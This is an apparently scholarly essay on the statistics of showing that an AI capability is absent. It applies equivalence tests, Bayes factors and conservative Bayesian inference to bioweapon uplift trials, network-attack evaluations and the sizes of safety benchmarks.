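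The deepest disagreement is about whether results that did not occur should matter. Error Statistics' *My BJPS paper* (2025) traces it to the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence in the data lies in the ratio of their probabilities under each hypothesis. Suppose two evaluators each finish with one success in 473 trials, but one planned 473 trials from the start, while the other planned 299 and extended the test after a success. They have the same evidence about p under the likelihood principle but not under severity, because the first plan certifies a model at the threshold just under 5 percent of the time and the second does so about 7.6 percent of the time. Mayo (2025) argues that a method still has these error rates even if it does not take them into account. Her point seems decisive when a developer can choose when to stop testing, at least for the question of how often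 unsafe models would pass.

### When the maxim misleads

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is good advice about a test that would probably have missed the capability, but wrong about one that would probably have found it. The 2,995 straight failures needed to certify a 0.1 percent threshold are strong evidence against a success rate of 0.1 percent or higher, but very weak evidence against a rate of one in a million. Anyone who cites the maxim against a long run of failures should therefore specify the success rate they are still concerned about.

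When we hear that there is "no evidence" of harm, Altman and Bland advise first asking whether there is any information at all. If there is, they advise looking at the effect size and its confidence interval, not just the p-value. They did not mean the maxim as a reason to dismiss every negative study.

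## Equivalence tests and the human uplift trials

To show that an uplift is absent, researchers first fix an equivalence margin, the smallest uplift that would matter. They then have to reject the null hypothesis that the true uplift is at least that large.

Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points, and researchers give 200 of 400 novices, chosen at random, access to a model. With the model, 24 people succeed (12 percent), and without it, 20 do (10 percent). The observed uplift is 2 points, with a standard error of 3.1 points. That is 2.6 standard errors below the margin, so if the true uplift were 10 points, a result this low would occur about 0.5 percent of the time. The researchers reject the null hypothesis and conclude that the uplift is below 10 points. The 95 percent upper bound is 2 + 1.645 × 3.1, or 7.1 points. If the margin had been 5 points, the p-value would have been 17 percent,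 and they could not have concluded that the uplift was below the margin.

An ordinary test of "no uplift" is non-significant both for this trial and for the 40-person trial in which six people succeeded with the model and three without it. The test against a margin distinguishes the two, because the 40-person trial cannot exclude even an uplift of 30 percentage points (p ≈ 0.12). A large trial can also reject both null hypotheses, which means the model helps people but by less than the margin.

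### Two one-sided tests

Drug regulators use this kind of test when a company wants to sell a generic copy of a medicine. They usually require the average exposure to the drug in the blood to be between 80 and 125 percent of what the original produces. The company runs two tests:

1. The null hypothesis of the first is that the ratio is 80 percent or less.
2. The null hypothesis of the second is that the ratio is 125 percent or more.

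The copy passes only if the company rejects both null hypotheses at the 5 percent level. This is the "two one-sided tests" procedure, or TOST, which Donald Schuirmann compared in 1987 with the practice of accepting a null hypothesis because the test had high power. As in the joint claim about five capabilities, the overall error rate stays at 5 percent because a copy whose true ratio is outside the limits has to pass a test it should fail. In practice, the company can check that a 90 percent confidence interval lies wholly between the two limits, since that interval leaves 5 percent on each side.

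A test of a generic drug needs both an upper and a lower limit because a copy that is too weak fails to treat the patient and one that is too strong may poison them. A model that makes novices worse at a harmful task is not dangerous in this respect, so an uplift trial needs only the upper limit. Drug researchers call the one-limit version a non-inferiority test because they use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The lower side is still worth checking, since a large negative uplift may mean that the trial went wrong.

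### Choosing the margin

In non-inferiority drug trials, regulators base the margin on the benefit of the existing treatment and commonly require the new drug to preserve at least half of it. Uplift trials have no such reference point. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) states that it is not yet clear what increase in access to information would be dangerous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) still reported a lack of consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

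One way to set the margin is to derive it from the amount of harm officials will accept, as with the threshold p0. If they expect 200 novices a year to attempt something harmful and will accept at most one extra success a year, the margin is half a percentage point. Very few trials could exclude an uplift that small, so researchers often use a ratio instead. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose dividing performance with the model by performance without it, and give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect of concern.

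The two scales can lead to opposite conclusions. If 6 percent of novices succeed unaided, a doubling adds 6 percentage points, but if 0.1 percent do, it adds only 0.1 points. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio has a zero denominator. If some people succeed with the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people an ability they did not have. If nobody succeeds in either group, the ratio is undefined, but the uplift in points can still be bounded. With no successes among 77 people who have the model, their success rate is below 3.8 percent at 95 percent confidence, and the uplift cannot be larger than that.

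Researchers also have to commit to the margin before they see the results. Suppose that 10 points is the uplift that matters, and that the model in the trial with 200 people in each group raises success from 10 to 20 percent. A test with a 10-point margin wrongly certifies absence about 5 percent of the time. A developer who is willing to switch to a 15-point margin after seeing the data will wrongly certify absence about 41 percent of the time.

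A late choice of margin does not affect the validity of the upper bound. The method used to conclude that the uplift is below 7.1 points gives a correct bound at least 95 percent of the time, whatever the margin. But the late choice undermines the further claim that 7.1 points is too little to matter.

### OpenAI's trial and the disputed correction

One early uplift trial set no equivalence margin, and its result was disputed. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants answered questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists who did not know which group an answer came from scored its accuracy out of 10. The mean score was higher with GPT-4, by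 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and described the uplift as at most mild.

OpenAI compared five measures of performance on five tasks in two groups of people and applied a Bonferroni correction. Correcting over all 50 comparisons would require a p-value of 0.001 or less for each to be significant. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison.

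The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the correction was the wrong tool. It guards against researchers trying many comparisons and reporting whichever looks interesting, whereas this trial tested one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had, probably by accident, done the reverse of hunting for significance and so underreported a risk. He also noted that groups of 25 are small and that failing to reject a null hypothesis does not prove it.

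Marcus seems right about the correction, but two of his other arguments are weaker. He notes that on each of the five tasks, experts with GPT-4 were more likely to reach a score of 8, which would happen by chance only one time in 32 if each task were a coin toss. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain stronger participants, every task would tend to favour it. He also highlights one task on which four of 25 experts with the model reached that score, compared with one of 25 without it. A one-sided Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.17 for that difference, and this doesn't account for choosing the most striking of several tasks, which is the problem corrections are meant to address.

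OpenAI's correction made it harder to find a danger. If OpenAI had instead taken harmful uplift as the null hypothesis and tried to show, task by task, that the uplift was below a margin, the same correction would have made it harder to declare safety, which is the cautious direction. OpenAI noted that standard methods aim to minimise false positives, while a missed danger may do much more harm.

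The footnote gives enough information for a rough upper bound on the experts' gain, assuming it refers to their gain of 0.88 points. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level is significant only if the lower confidence bound is above zero, which means it is less than 0.88 points below the estimate. The upper bound is the same distance above the estimate, so it is below 1.76 points. OpenAI said it could not answer whether a gain of 1.76 points out of 10 would be dangerous.

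A red-team study by RAND drew a firmer conclusion from less data. According to Walsh (2024), 15 teams of three planned biological attacks, some with a chatbot and some without, and RAND announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack by a non-state actor. Walsh said this may be an overstatement, because the study tested only people's ability to produce a plan. He also noted that the same differences in score might have been significant with more participants. RAND added a late team of people experienced with language models, and it scored almost twice as high on average as the corresponding red teams. When teams differ that much, comparing a few per group gives a wide confidence interval, which can show equivalence only if the margin is very large.

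### What 153 novices can exclude

The trial by Hong and colleagues is much larger, and it measured what people did in a laboratory instead of what they wrote. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five biological tasks, using harmless materials, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

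The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval excludes a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling.

Strictly, an equivalence test at the 5 percent level uses a one-sided upper bound, which is lower than the upper end of a two-sided interval. That bound is about 2.2 when calculated by the same type of method as the published interval. The table gives approximate one-sided p-values for several margins.

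| Null hypothesis: models multiply the success rate by at least | p-value | Excluded at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16% | No |
| 2 | 7% | No |
| 3 | 1.4% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.06% | Yes |

The result looks more reassuring when uplift is measured in percentage points. The same data exclude an uplift of 10 points (p-value about 0.6 percent), and the upper bound on the uplift is about 5.4 points. The two scales give different results because five successes out of 76 are also compatible with a true unaided rate of 4 percent. Doubling that rate would add only 4 points, too little for this trial to exclude.

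A reader who wants to call the result evidence of absence therefore has to choose both a margin and a scale, because the paper specifies neither. Hong and colleagues describe a superiority trial, which is designed to show that the group with models does better. They planned a one-sided test for that difference and report no equivalence margin. Anyone who now chooses a margin, whether 2, 3 or 10 points, does so after seeing the data. The researchers could have fixed one after the study had ended but before they learned who had been in which group. They lowered the pass mark for one task at that stage, when they could not have done so to favour either result.

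The trial was too small to exclude a doubling because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, which required about 75 people per group for 90 percent power. The actual rate without models was about a third of what they expected. When both groups have the same true success rate p and n people each, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is roughly

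√(2(1 − p)/(pn)).

For an 80 percent chance of excluding a doubling, the logarithm of 2 (0.693) has to be about 2.49 of these standard errors, the sum of 1.645 for the 5 percent error rate and 0.84 for the power. With p at 6.6 percent, this requires about 365 people per group, almost five times as many as took part. If only 1 percent of novices succeeded unaided, the trial would need about 2,550 per group. With 76 people per group, the researchers would have had only about a 30 percent chance of excluding a doubling, even if the models made no difference.

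The result also depends on very few people. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, warns that one or two lucky participants can change it. If five people with models had succeeded instead of four, the 95 percent interval would have extended just past 3, and the trial would not have excluded a tripling by that standard.

To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. It estimates that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence.) For the core sequence alone, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The raw ratio of 0.79 suggested that language models slightly hindered people, but the pooled estimates suggest that they helped a little,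 because people with access did better on four of the five tasks and got further through almost every sequence of steps. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Both analyses are compatible with a doubling of success and make a tripling unlikely. The abstract's conclusion that the models "did not substantially increase" completion is therefore fair only if a doubling does not count as substantial.

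Dropouts are also a problem, more so for showing absence than for showing uplift. Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts them as failures, which makes the two groups look more alike. This is cautious in a superiority trial, but in an equivalence trial it makes a finding of absence more likely. On the cell-culture task, 69 percent of people with models and 55 percent of those without succeeded in the main analysis (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80 and 63 percent (p = 0.025). An equivalence trial should report both analyses and claim absence only if both rule out an effect as large as the margin.

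### A different answer from computer-based tasks

The bound from the laboratory trial does not hold for other kinds of work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on biological problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

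The lower end of this interval is almost exactly the upper end of the laboratory one. Roughly the same models improved novices' accuracy on questions by a factor of at least 2.5 and their completion of the laboratory task by a factor of at most 2.5. The studies do not contradict each other, because one measured accuracy on questions and the other measured completion of a long physical task. But a developer could report high uplift from the questions or low uplift from the laboratory task, depending on which one it ran.

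The computer-based study also has weaknesses. Ten participants switched between working with and without models from one task to the next, and a few found the answers to some public questions online. Neither seems likely to account for a fourfold difference. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat novices who used them, which suggests that the novices did not get all the help the models could give. Their estimate may therefore be too low for people who are better at using a model. The laboratory trial's estimate may be too low for the same reason, since 40 percent of participants with models never uploaded an image for analysis.

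### Small groups and release decisions

Most of the trials that companies have run themselves had far fewer participants. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. For the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

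In the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people with Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the control group, a significant difference. People with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high and people with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.5 times as high, but neither difference was significant. Anthropic released Opus 4 under its stricter safety standard and Sonnet 4 under the lower one, based on these and several other evaluations.

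The non-significant ratio for Sonnet 4 gives little support to the claim that its uplift was smaller than that of Opus 4. The interval for a non-significant result includes "no effect" (a ratio of 1), and a symmetric interval extends equally far above the estimate. For a ratio of 1.7, the upper limit is therefore at least 2.4 if the analysts subtracted the two scores and treated the control score as known, or at least 2.9 if they used the logarithm of the ratio. Both figures are close to or above the 2.5 observed for Opus 4. A margin test would have required Anthropic to specify which ratio was too high for the lower standard and to show that Sonnet 4's interval stayed below it. Groups of this size could rarely show that for a ratio as low as 2.

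These ratios also vary a good deal because of chance and differences between trials. An earlier trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the same kind of task, found a significant ratio of 2.1, while the later one found a non-significant 1.5. A ratio of scores is also hard to convert into risk, because a plan that scores 2.5 times as high on a rubric is not necessarily 2.5 times as likely to work.

Outsiders can check very little of this evidence. In their review, Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and RAND. Only OpenAI's has public data, and they could not give the number of participants for four of the nine.

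### Larger trials or richer descriptions

Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to treat uplift trials more like drug safety trials. They recommend choosing a sample size that gives at least 95 percent power to detect the smallest effect of concern, following every non-significant result with an equivalence test, correcting only lightly for multiple comparisons, and reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values. They also want government institutes to review and register each plan confidentially before data collection begins.

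Their power requirement should also cover excluding an effect, because a trial large enough to detect one may be too small to exclude it. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed unaided, a trial needs about 45 people per group for a 95 percent chance of detecting a fivefold increase. If the model gives no help, it needs about 120 per group for a 95 percent chance of excluding that increase. Exclusion takes more people because a model that gives no help leaves both groups with only a few successes, and a ratio of two small counts is imprecise. Researchers who hope to show absence should therefore plan for the larger sample. A fivefold margin is also generous, since the laboratory trial excluded it easily and many people would worry about a model that tripled the number of novices who succeed.

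*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.5 percent for novel causal claims. This level requires strong evidence of danger if the claim is that a model gives uplift, but strong evidence of safety if the claim is that uplift is below a margin. The laboratory trial's p-value of 1.4 percent against a tripling would not meet it. Guidelines of this kind should specify which null hypothesis the level applies to.

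*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for most uplift studies, because people differ so much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is so hard to measure. The group, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also expects most such studies to be too small for real statistical power. In its own pilot, with ten employees who had never done laboratory work, three of the five with ChatGPT completed the task at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. This threefold difference was not statistically significant (one-sided Fisher's test, p = 0.26). The group recommends that researchers instead record in detail where participants get stuck and how the model helps or misleads them.

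Uplift trials will probably be small, for practical reasons. OpenAI limited its number of participants because each one learned something about creating biological threats. Hong and colleagues avoided that problem by using harmless stand-in tasks, but still had to staff a laboratory for eight weeks. Detailed observation also reveals things that a success rate doesn't show. In early sessions at Los Alamos, for example, volunteers repeatedly got instructions from the model to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

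Differences between people do not alone rule out a test, however. Random assignment spreads these differences across both groups, and they widen the interval without making its error rate wrong. Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" choice that needs a single answer. But Anthropic faced a very similar choice when it decided which of two safety standards to apply to each model.

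Discovering uplift and ruling it out also call for different tasks. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since a trial cannot show uplift if most of the control group succeeds anyway. Such a task is good for discovering uplift but nearly useless for excluding a given ratio, because the upper bound on the ratio is enormous when hardly anyone succeeds unaided. Researchers who choose such a task should set their margin in percentage points. Even a small study can then report an upper bound alongside its observations, though with five people in each group the bound leaves almost any uplift possible.

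## Bayesian evidence that a capability is absent

Bayesian methods can support the hypothesis that a model's success rate is exactly zero. Confidence bounds and equivalence tests cannot, although they can exclude a success rate of 1 percent or an uplift of 10 points. In a Bayesian analysis, the evaluator starts with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the test, and uses Bayes's theorem to turn it into a posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the results. The prior determines whether the posterior can ever favour "the model never succeeds".

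### Why an even prior never reaches zero

The traditional prior spreads its weight evenly over every success rate p from 0 to 100 percent. After 299 failures, it gives a 95.1 percent probability that p is below 1 percent. This is almost the same as the confidence level of the ordinary bound, but it is a probability about this particular model. The probability that p is exactly zero remains zero whatever the data, because an even spread gives every single value a probability of zero.

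The philosopher C. D. Broad showed in 1918 that, under this kind of prior, a general law remains improbable when only a small share of its cases have been observed. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) retell his result in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*. If all m members of a sample from a population of n have some property, the probability that all n have it is (m + 1)/(n + 1). Suppose people will make a million attempts with a model, and the 299 failed trials are the first of them. The probability that all million attempts fail is then 300 in 1,000,001, or 0.03 percent. Harold Jeffreys, the geophysicist who did most to develop Bayesian tests, called Broad's result "preposterous" because it meant that nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples.

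### Putting prior weight on zero

Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch remedied this between 1919 and 1923 by giving the general law a probability of its own. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane applied the same idea to a sample with no successes. He gave the hypothesis p = 0 a prior probability of k and spread the remaining 1 − k over the other values of p.

If p is zero, all n trials fail with probability 1. If p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the probability that all n fail is the average of (1 − p)^n over that range, which is 1/(n + 1). The failures are therefore n + 1 times as probable if the model never succeeds. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds. Written as a probability, Haldane's result is

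P(p = 0 after n failures) = (n + 1)k / (nk + 1).

After 299 failures, the Bayes factor in favor of the model never succeeding is 300. This raises an evaluator's probability that the model never succeeds from 50 percent to 99.7 percent, from 1 percent to 75 percent, or from 0.1 percent to 23 percent, depending on where the evaluator began.

A Bayes factor can also distinguish evidence of no effect from inconclusive data, which a non-significant result alone cannot do. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) explains that a Bayes factor well above 1 in favour of no effect is evidence that the effect is absent, while one close to 1 provides little evidence either way.

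In another example, Haldane could take his prior from biology. He wanted to know whether two genes of a primrose lay on different chromosomes, in which case exactly half the offspring should show new combinations of the two traits. The plant has twelve pairs of chromosomes, so two genes chosen at random lie on different pairs 11 times in 12. If they lie on the same pair, the share of new combinations can be anything up to a half. Of 400 seedlings, 160 showed new combinations, which cut the probability that the genes lay on different chromosomes from 92 percent to 2.8 percent. Evaluators have no comparable basis for estimating what share of models can never break into a network, or how often the others succeed.

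### How the alternative decides the answer

The Bayes factor of 300 depends on spreading the alternative evenly over all success rates from 0 to 100 percent. The table shows the Bayes factors for the same 299 failures when the alternative has a lower maximum rate.

| Alternative spreads evenly from 0 to | Bayes factor for "never succeeds" | Posterior probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
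| 100% | 300 | 99.7% |
| 10% | 30 | 96.8% |
| 1% | 3.2 | 76% |
| 0.1% | 1.16 | 54% |
| 0.01% | 1.01 | 50% |

The widest alternative puts 99 percent of its weight on success rates above 1 percent, and a model with such a rate would rarely fail 299 times in a row. Under an alternative that stops at 0.1 percent, a clean run has an 86 percent chance, so observing one is only weak evidence against that alternative. The Bayes factor of 300 is therefore mostly evidence that the model doesn't succeed often, and the clean run provides almost no evidence against a success rate of one in 2,000.

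With the widest alternative, even a short test can seem to give strong evidence of absence. Claude Opus 4.6's ten failures on AISI's corporate network give a Bayes factor of 11, which would raise the probability that the model never succeeds from a prior of 50 percent to 92 percent, even though ten failures cannot rule out a success rate of one in five. An evaluator who certified absence whenever this Bayes factor reached 20 would need only 19 trials without a success. A model with a 10 percent success rate would pass 14 percent of the time, and one with a 1 percent rate would pass 83 percent of the time.

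The same problem arises in uplift trials. In 1935 Jeffreys published a Bayesian test for comparing two proportions. Its alternative hypothesis allows each proportion to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, independently of the other. Applied to the laboratory trial of 153 novices, the test gives a Bayes factor of 9.8 in favour of no difference, even though the trial could not exclude a doubling of the success rate. Under Jeffreys's alternative, the two success rates differ by 33 percentage points on average, and the trial certainly counts against a difference that large. If we compare "no difference" with "the models double the success rate", and give each hypothesis the baseline rate that fits the data best, the results are only about 2.6 times as probable under no difference.

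A Bayes factor can favour a null hypothesis that fits the data badly, provided the alternative fits worse. Smithson (2019), in *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?*, warns that the data may support some third hypothesis much more strongly than either. Suppose a model succeeds in seven of 299 trials, and an evaluator compares a success rate of exactly 1 percent with an alternative spread evenly over all rates. The Bayes factor is 6.3 in favour of 1 percent. But the observed rate is 2.3 percent, and the data are seven times as probable at that rate as at 1 percent. A significance test would reject 1 percent in favour of a higher rate, with a p-value of about 3 percent. Such conflicts are more likely in larger tests because, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes, the Bayes factor for a given p-value increasingly favours the null as the sample grows.

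### Reporting a range of priors

One reply to the objection that the prior determines the result is to show how much the result changes with the prior. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* does this for a trial of an app. When the spread of effects allowed under the alternative hypothesis widens from 0.2 to 1.0, the Bayes factor falls from 2.6 to 1.3, and neither value is strong evidence.

*A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), which concerns a method for explaining single cases in social science, reports one Bayes factor with even weights and another for the worst case. For a capability test, such a range is useful only if the alternative hypothesis starts at a threshold success rate. If it includes every rate above zero, a sceptic can put all the weight on a rate of one in a billion, and the worst-case Bayes factor is 1 after any feasible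 number of failures.

If the alternative is instead that p is at least 1 percent, with a uniform prior over those rates, 299 failures give a Bayes factor of about 6,060 in favor of "never succeeds." The Bayes factor is lowest when the prior puts all its weight on exactly 1 percent, because the failures are most probable at that rate. It is then 1/0.99^299, or 20.2.

This worst-case figure is also the e-value from betting everything on the model never succeeding, so certifying only when it reaches 20 keeps the false-certification rate at or below 5 percent. Applying the same rule to the even-weights figure does not guarantee that limit for a model exactly at the threshold. The claim has also changed, because the 20.2 compares a success rate of zero with rates of at least 1 percent and leaves out every rate between them.

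### Conservative Bayesian inference

Reliability engineers face the same difficulty with software that shuts down a nuclear reactor or drives a car. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as a 90 percent probability that the software has no faults. The assessor then uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that is least favorable to the safety claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gave an early version for an expert who makes a single claim. It starts from the view that people can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true.

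Suppose an evaluator assumes only that the model has a 50 percent chance of never succeeding, and wants to claim that its success rate p is below 1 percent. The worst prior puts the other 50 percent on exactly 1 percent, the dangerous rate that is hardest to detect. After 299 straight failures, the probability that the claim is true is at least 95.3 percent. That figure falls to 69 percent if the evaluator starts with a 10 percent chance that the model never succeeds, and to 17 percent if they start with 1 percent. With this method, the evaluator doesn't have to choose a shape for the rest of the prior, but still has to justify the starting probability.

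Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how much that arbitrary shape can contribute. With an even prior, software that has handled 4,602 requests without a malfunction has a 99 percent chance of handling the next 46. They then keep only a few facts from the even prior, such as the probability it gives to malfunction rates below one in a million, and let the rest take whatever shape gives the least assurance. Reaching the same 99 percent then requires between about 39,000 and 47,000 requests, depending on which facts they keep. For two other claims that also require 4,602 requests with an even prior, the worst case requires up to about 52,000. The even prior places nearly all its weight on high malfunction rates, which a short test rules out, while the worst case moves that weight to low rates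 that take much longer to exclude.

The worst prior also depends on the claim. Suppose the evaluator with the 50 percent starting belief wants the probability that the next 1,000 attempts all fail. If they reuse the prior that puts the other 50 percent on a success rate of 1 percent, they get a probability of 95 percent. The worst prior for this question puts that 50 percent on a success rate of about 0.18 percent, which is low enough to be plausible after 299 failures but high enough to make a success likely in the next 1,000 attempts. The probability then falls to 69 percent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that using the worst prior for one question to answer another always gives an unjustifiably optimistic result.

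A single success can make the method useless unless the evaluator has stated enough beliefs in advance. If the evaluator's only stated belief is a 50 percent chance that the model never succeeds, one success refutes that hypothesis and leaves no stated belief about the other rates. In the worst case, the success rate could then be close to 100 percent, however many failures follow. Salako and Muhammad accept this as the right answer for someone with so little evidence. To avoid this result, the evaluator needs grounds before testing for thinking that the rate is very probably low, even if it isn't zero.

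According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the stated beliefs should rest on evidence from before the test. For software, this can include mathematical proofs about the code, its record in other settings and the quality of its development process. Evaluators of AI models have less evidence of this kind. They might cite the failures of a weaker model from the same family, but they would still have to justify the number they attach to that evidence. Salako and Muhammad concede that the stated beliefs will strongly influence the result when requirements are extremely strict.

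### Kaur's likelihood ratio and evidential ceiling

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, compares two exact harm rates instead of spreading the alternative hypothesis over a range of rates. Kaur describes the mathematics in the July 2026 preprint as elementary. The preprint's contribution is to calculate, before a test, the most evidence a clean result could provide.

Suppose an elevated-risk model produces harmful output with probability p₁ per prompt and an acceptable one with the lower probability p₀. If n prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that the model is the elevated-risk one are multiplied by

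Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n.

A clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts multiplies the odds of a 0.1 percent rate against a 0.05 percent rate by Λ = 0.77. An evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would then give the higher one a probability of 44 percent. For rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to 7 percent.

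Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed budget. The ceiling must be calculated separately for evidence of danger and evidence of safety. Harmful output on every prompt would be overwhelming evidence of danger, but that possibility does not make a clean result stronger evidence of safety. The ceiling for safety is the factor for zero harmful outputs. Relabelling or aggregating the results cannot raise it, because processing data cannot add information about the model. Kaur extends the formula to any procedure for eliciting harm by replacing p₁ and p₀ with the procedure's success rates against the two kinds of model.

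The paper's abstract claims that above a certain harm rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. For 520 prompts and a safe rate half the elevated one, that threshold is an elevated rate of 0.13 percent. When the elevated rate is 1 percent, Kaur calculates that a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one harmful output. But in that case a single harmful output also favours the safe rate, because a model with a 1 percent harm rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and one at 0.5 percent would produce between two and three. Kaur acknowledges this in the body of the paper. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a clean test could outweigh the warning from a confirmed failure, and Kaur treats separately the question of whether a model can produce the output at all.

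### The boundary for a feasible test

For small rates, Λ is close to e^(−n(p₁ − p₀)). Let r be the safe rate as a share of the elevated rate, N the largest feasible number of independent prompts, and τ the value that Λ has to reach before the evaluator counts the result as informative. A clean result can reach τ only if the elevated rate is above roughly

−ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

Suppose a test uses 100,000 prompts and the safe rate is half the elevated one. A clean result can then halve the odds only if the elevated rate is at least about 0.0014 percent, or one harmful output in 72,000 prompts. If the evaluator wants the odds to fall a hundredfold, this boundary rises to about 0.009 percent, or one in 11,000.

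Kaur's result is conditional on the rate falling below the boundary. Kaur doesn't claim that the rates of help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons do, since nobody has measured them well. The choice of N also depends on cost. Someone who could run a million prompts would have a boundary ten times lower, while for AISI's network attacks the feasible number is far below 100,000.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

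The value of τ comes from the costs of the two errors. Let L be the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Deploying has the lower expected loss when

P(unsafe) × L ≤ P(safe) × 1,

which means that the odds of "unsafe" after the test must be at most 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds multiplied by Λ, so the clean result must satisfy

Λ ≤ 1/(L × prior odds).

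With L at 100 and even prior odds, Λ must be 0.01 or lower. This threshold gives the earlier figure of 915 clean prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 1 percent from one of 0.5 percent. Distinguishing 0.01 percent from 0.005 percent takes 92,097 clean prompts.

The prior odds matter as much as the losses. The table compares harm rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, with L fixed at 100.

| Prior odds that the model is unsafe | Required Λ | Clean prompts needed |
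|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 0.001 | 1,372 |
| Even | 0.01 | 915 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 | 458 |
| 1 to 100 | 1 | 0 |

A developer who starts out 99 percent sure that the model is safe can skip the test. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion then rests entirely on the developer's own confidence. Kaur's template for reporting clean results includes the prior odds and the loss ratio, so that others can at least see them and substitute their own.

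### The audit of eight suites

Kaur applies these calculations to eight sets of test prompts. The table covers the five whose sizes appear in the paper's text. The last two columns, calculated with the formula for Λ, give the factor by which a clean result would divide the odds of the higher rate.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a halving from 1% | Clean result, 1% against 0.5% | Clean result, 0.1% against 0.05% |
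|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 3.5 | 1.13 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | – | 4.8 | 1.17 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 7.5 | 1.22 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 14 | 1.30 |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 39,000 | 2.9 |

None of the eight suites has 80 percent power to detect that a new model has halved a 1 percent harm rate, but four do when the starting rate is 8 percent. A clean result is much more informative about a 1 percent harm rate than the power column suggests, because it involves only one model rather than a comparison of two. At 0.1 percent, a clean result barely changes the odds for four of the five suites in the table.

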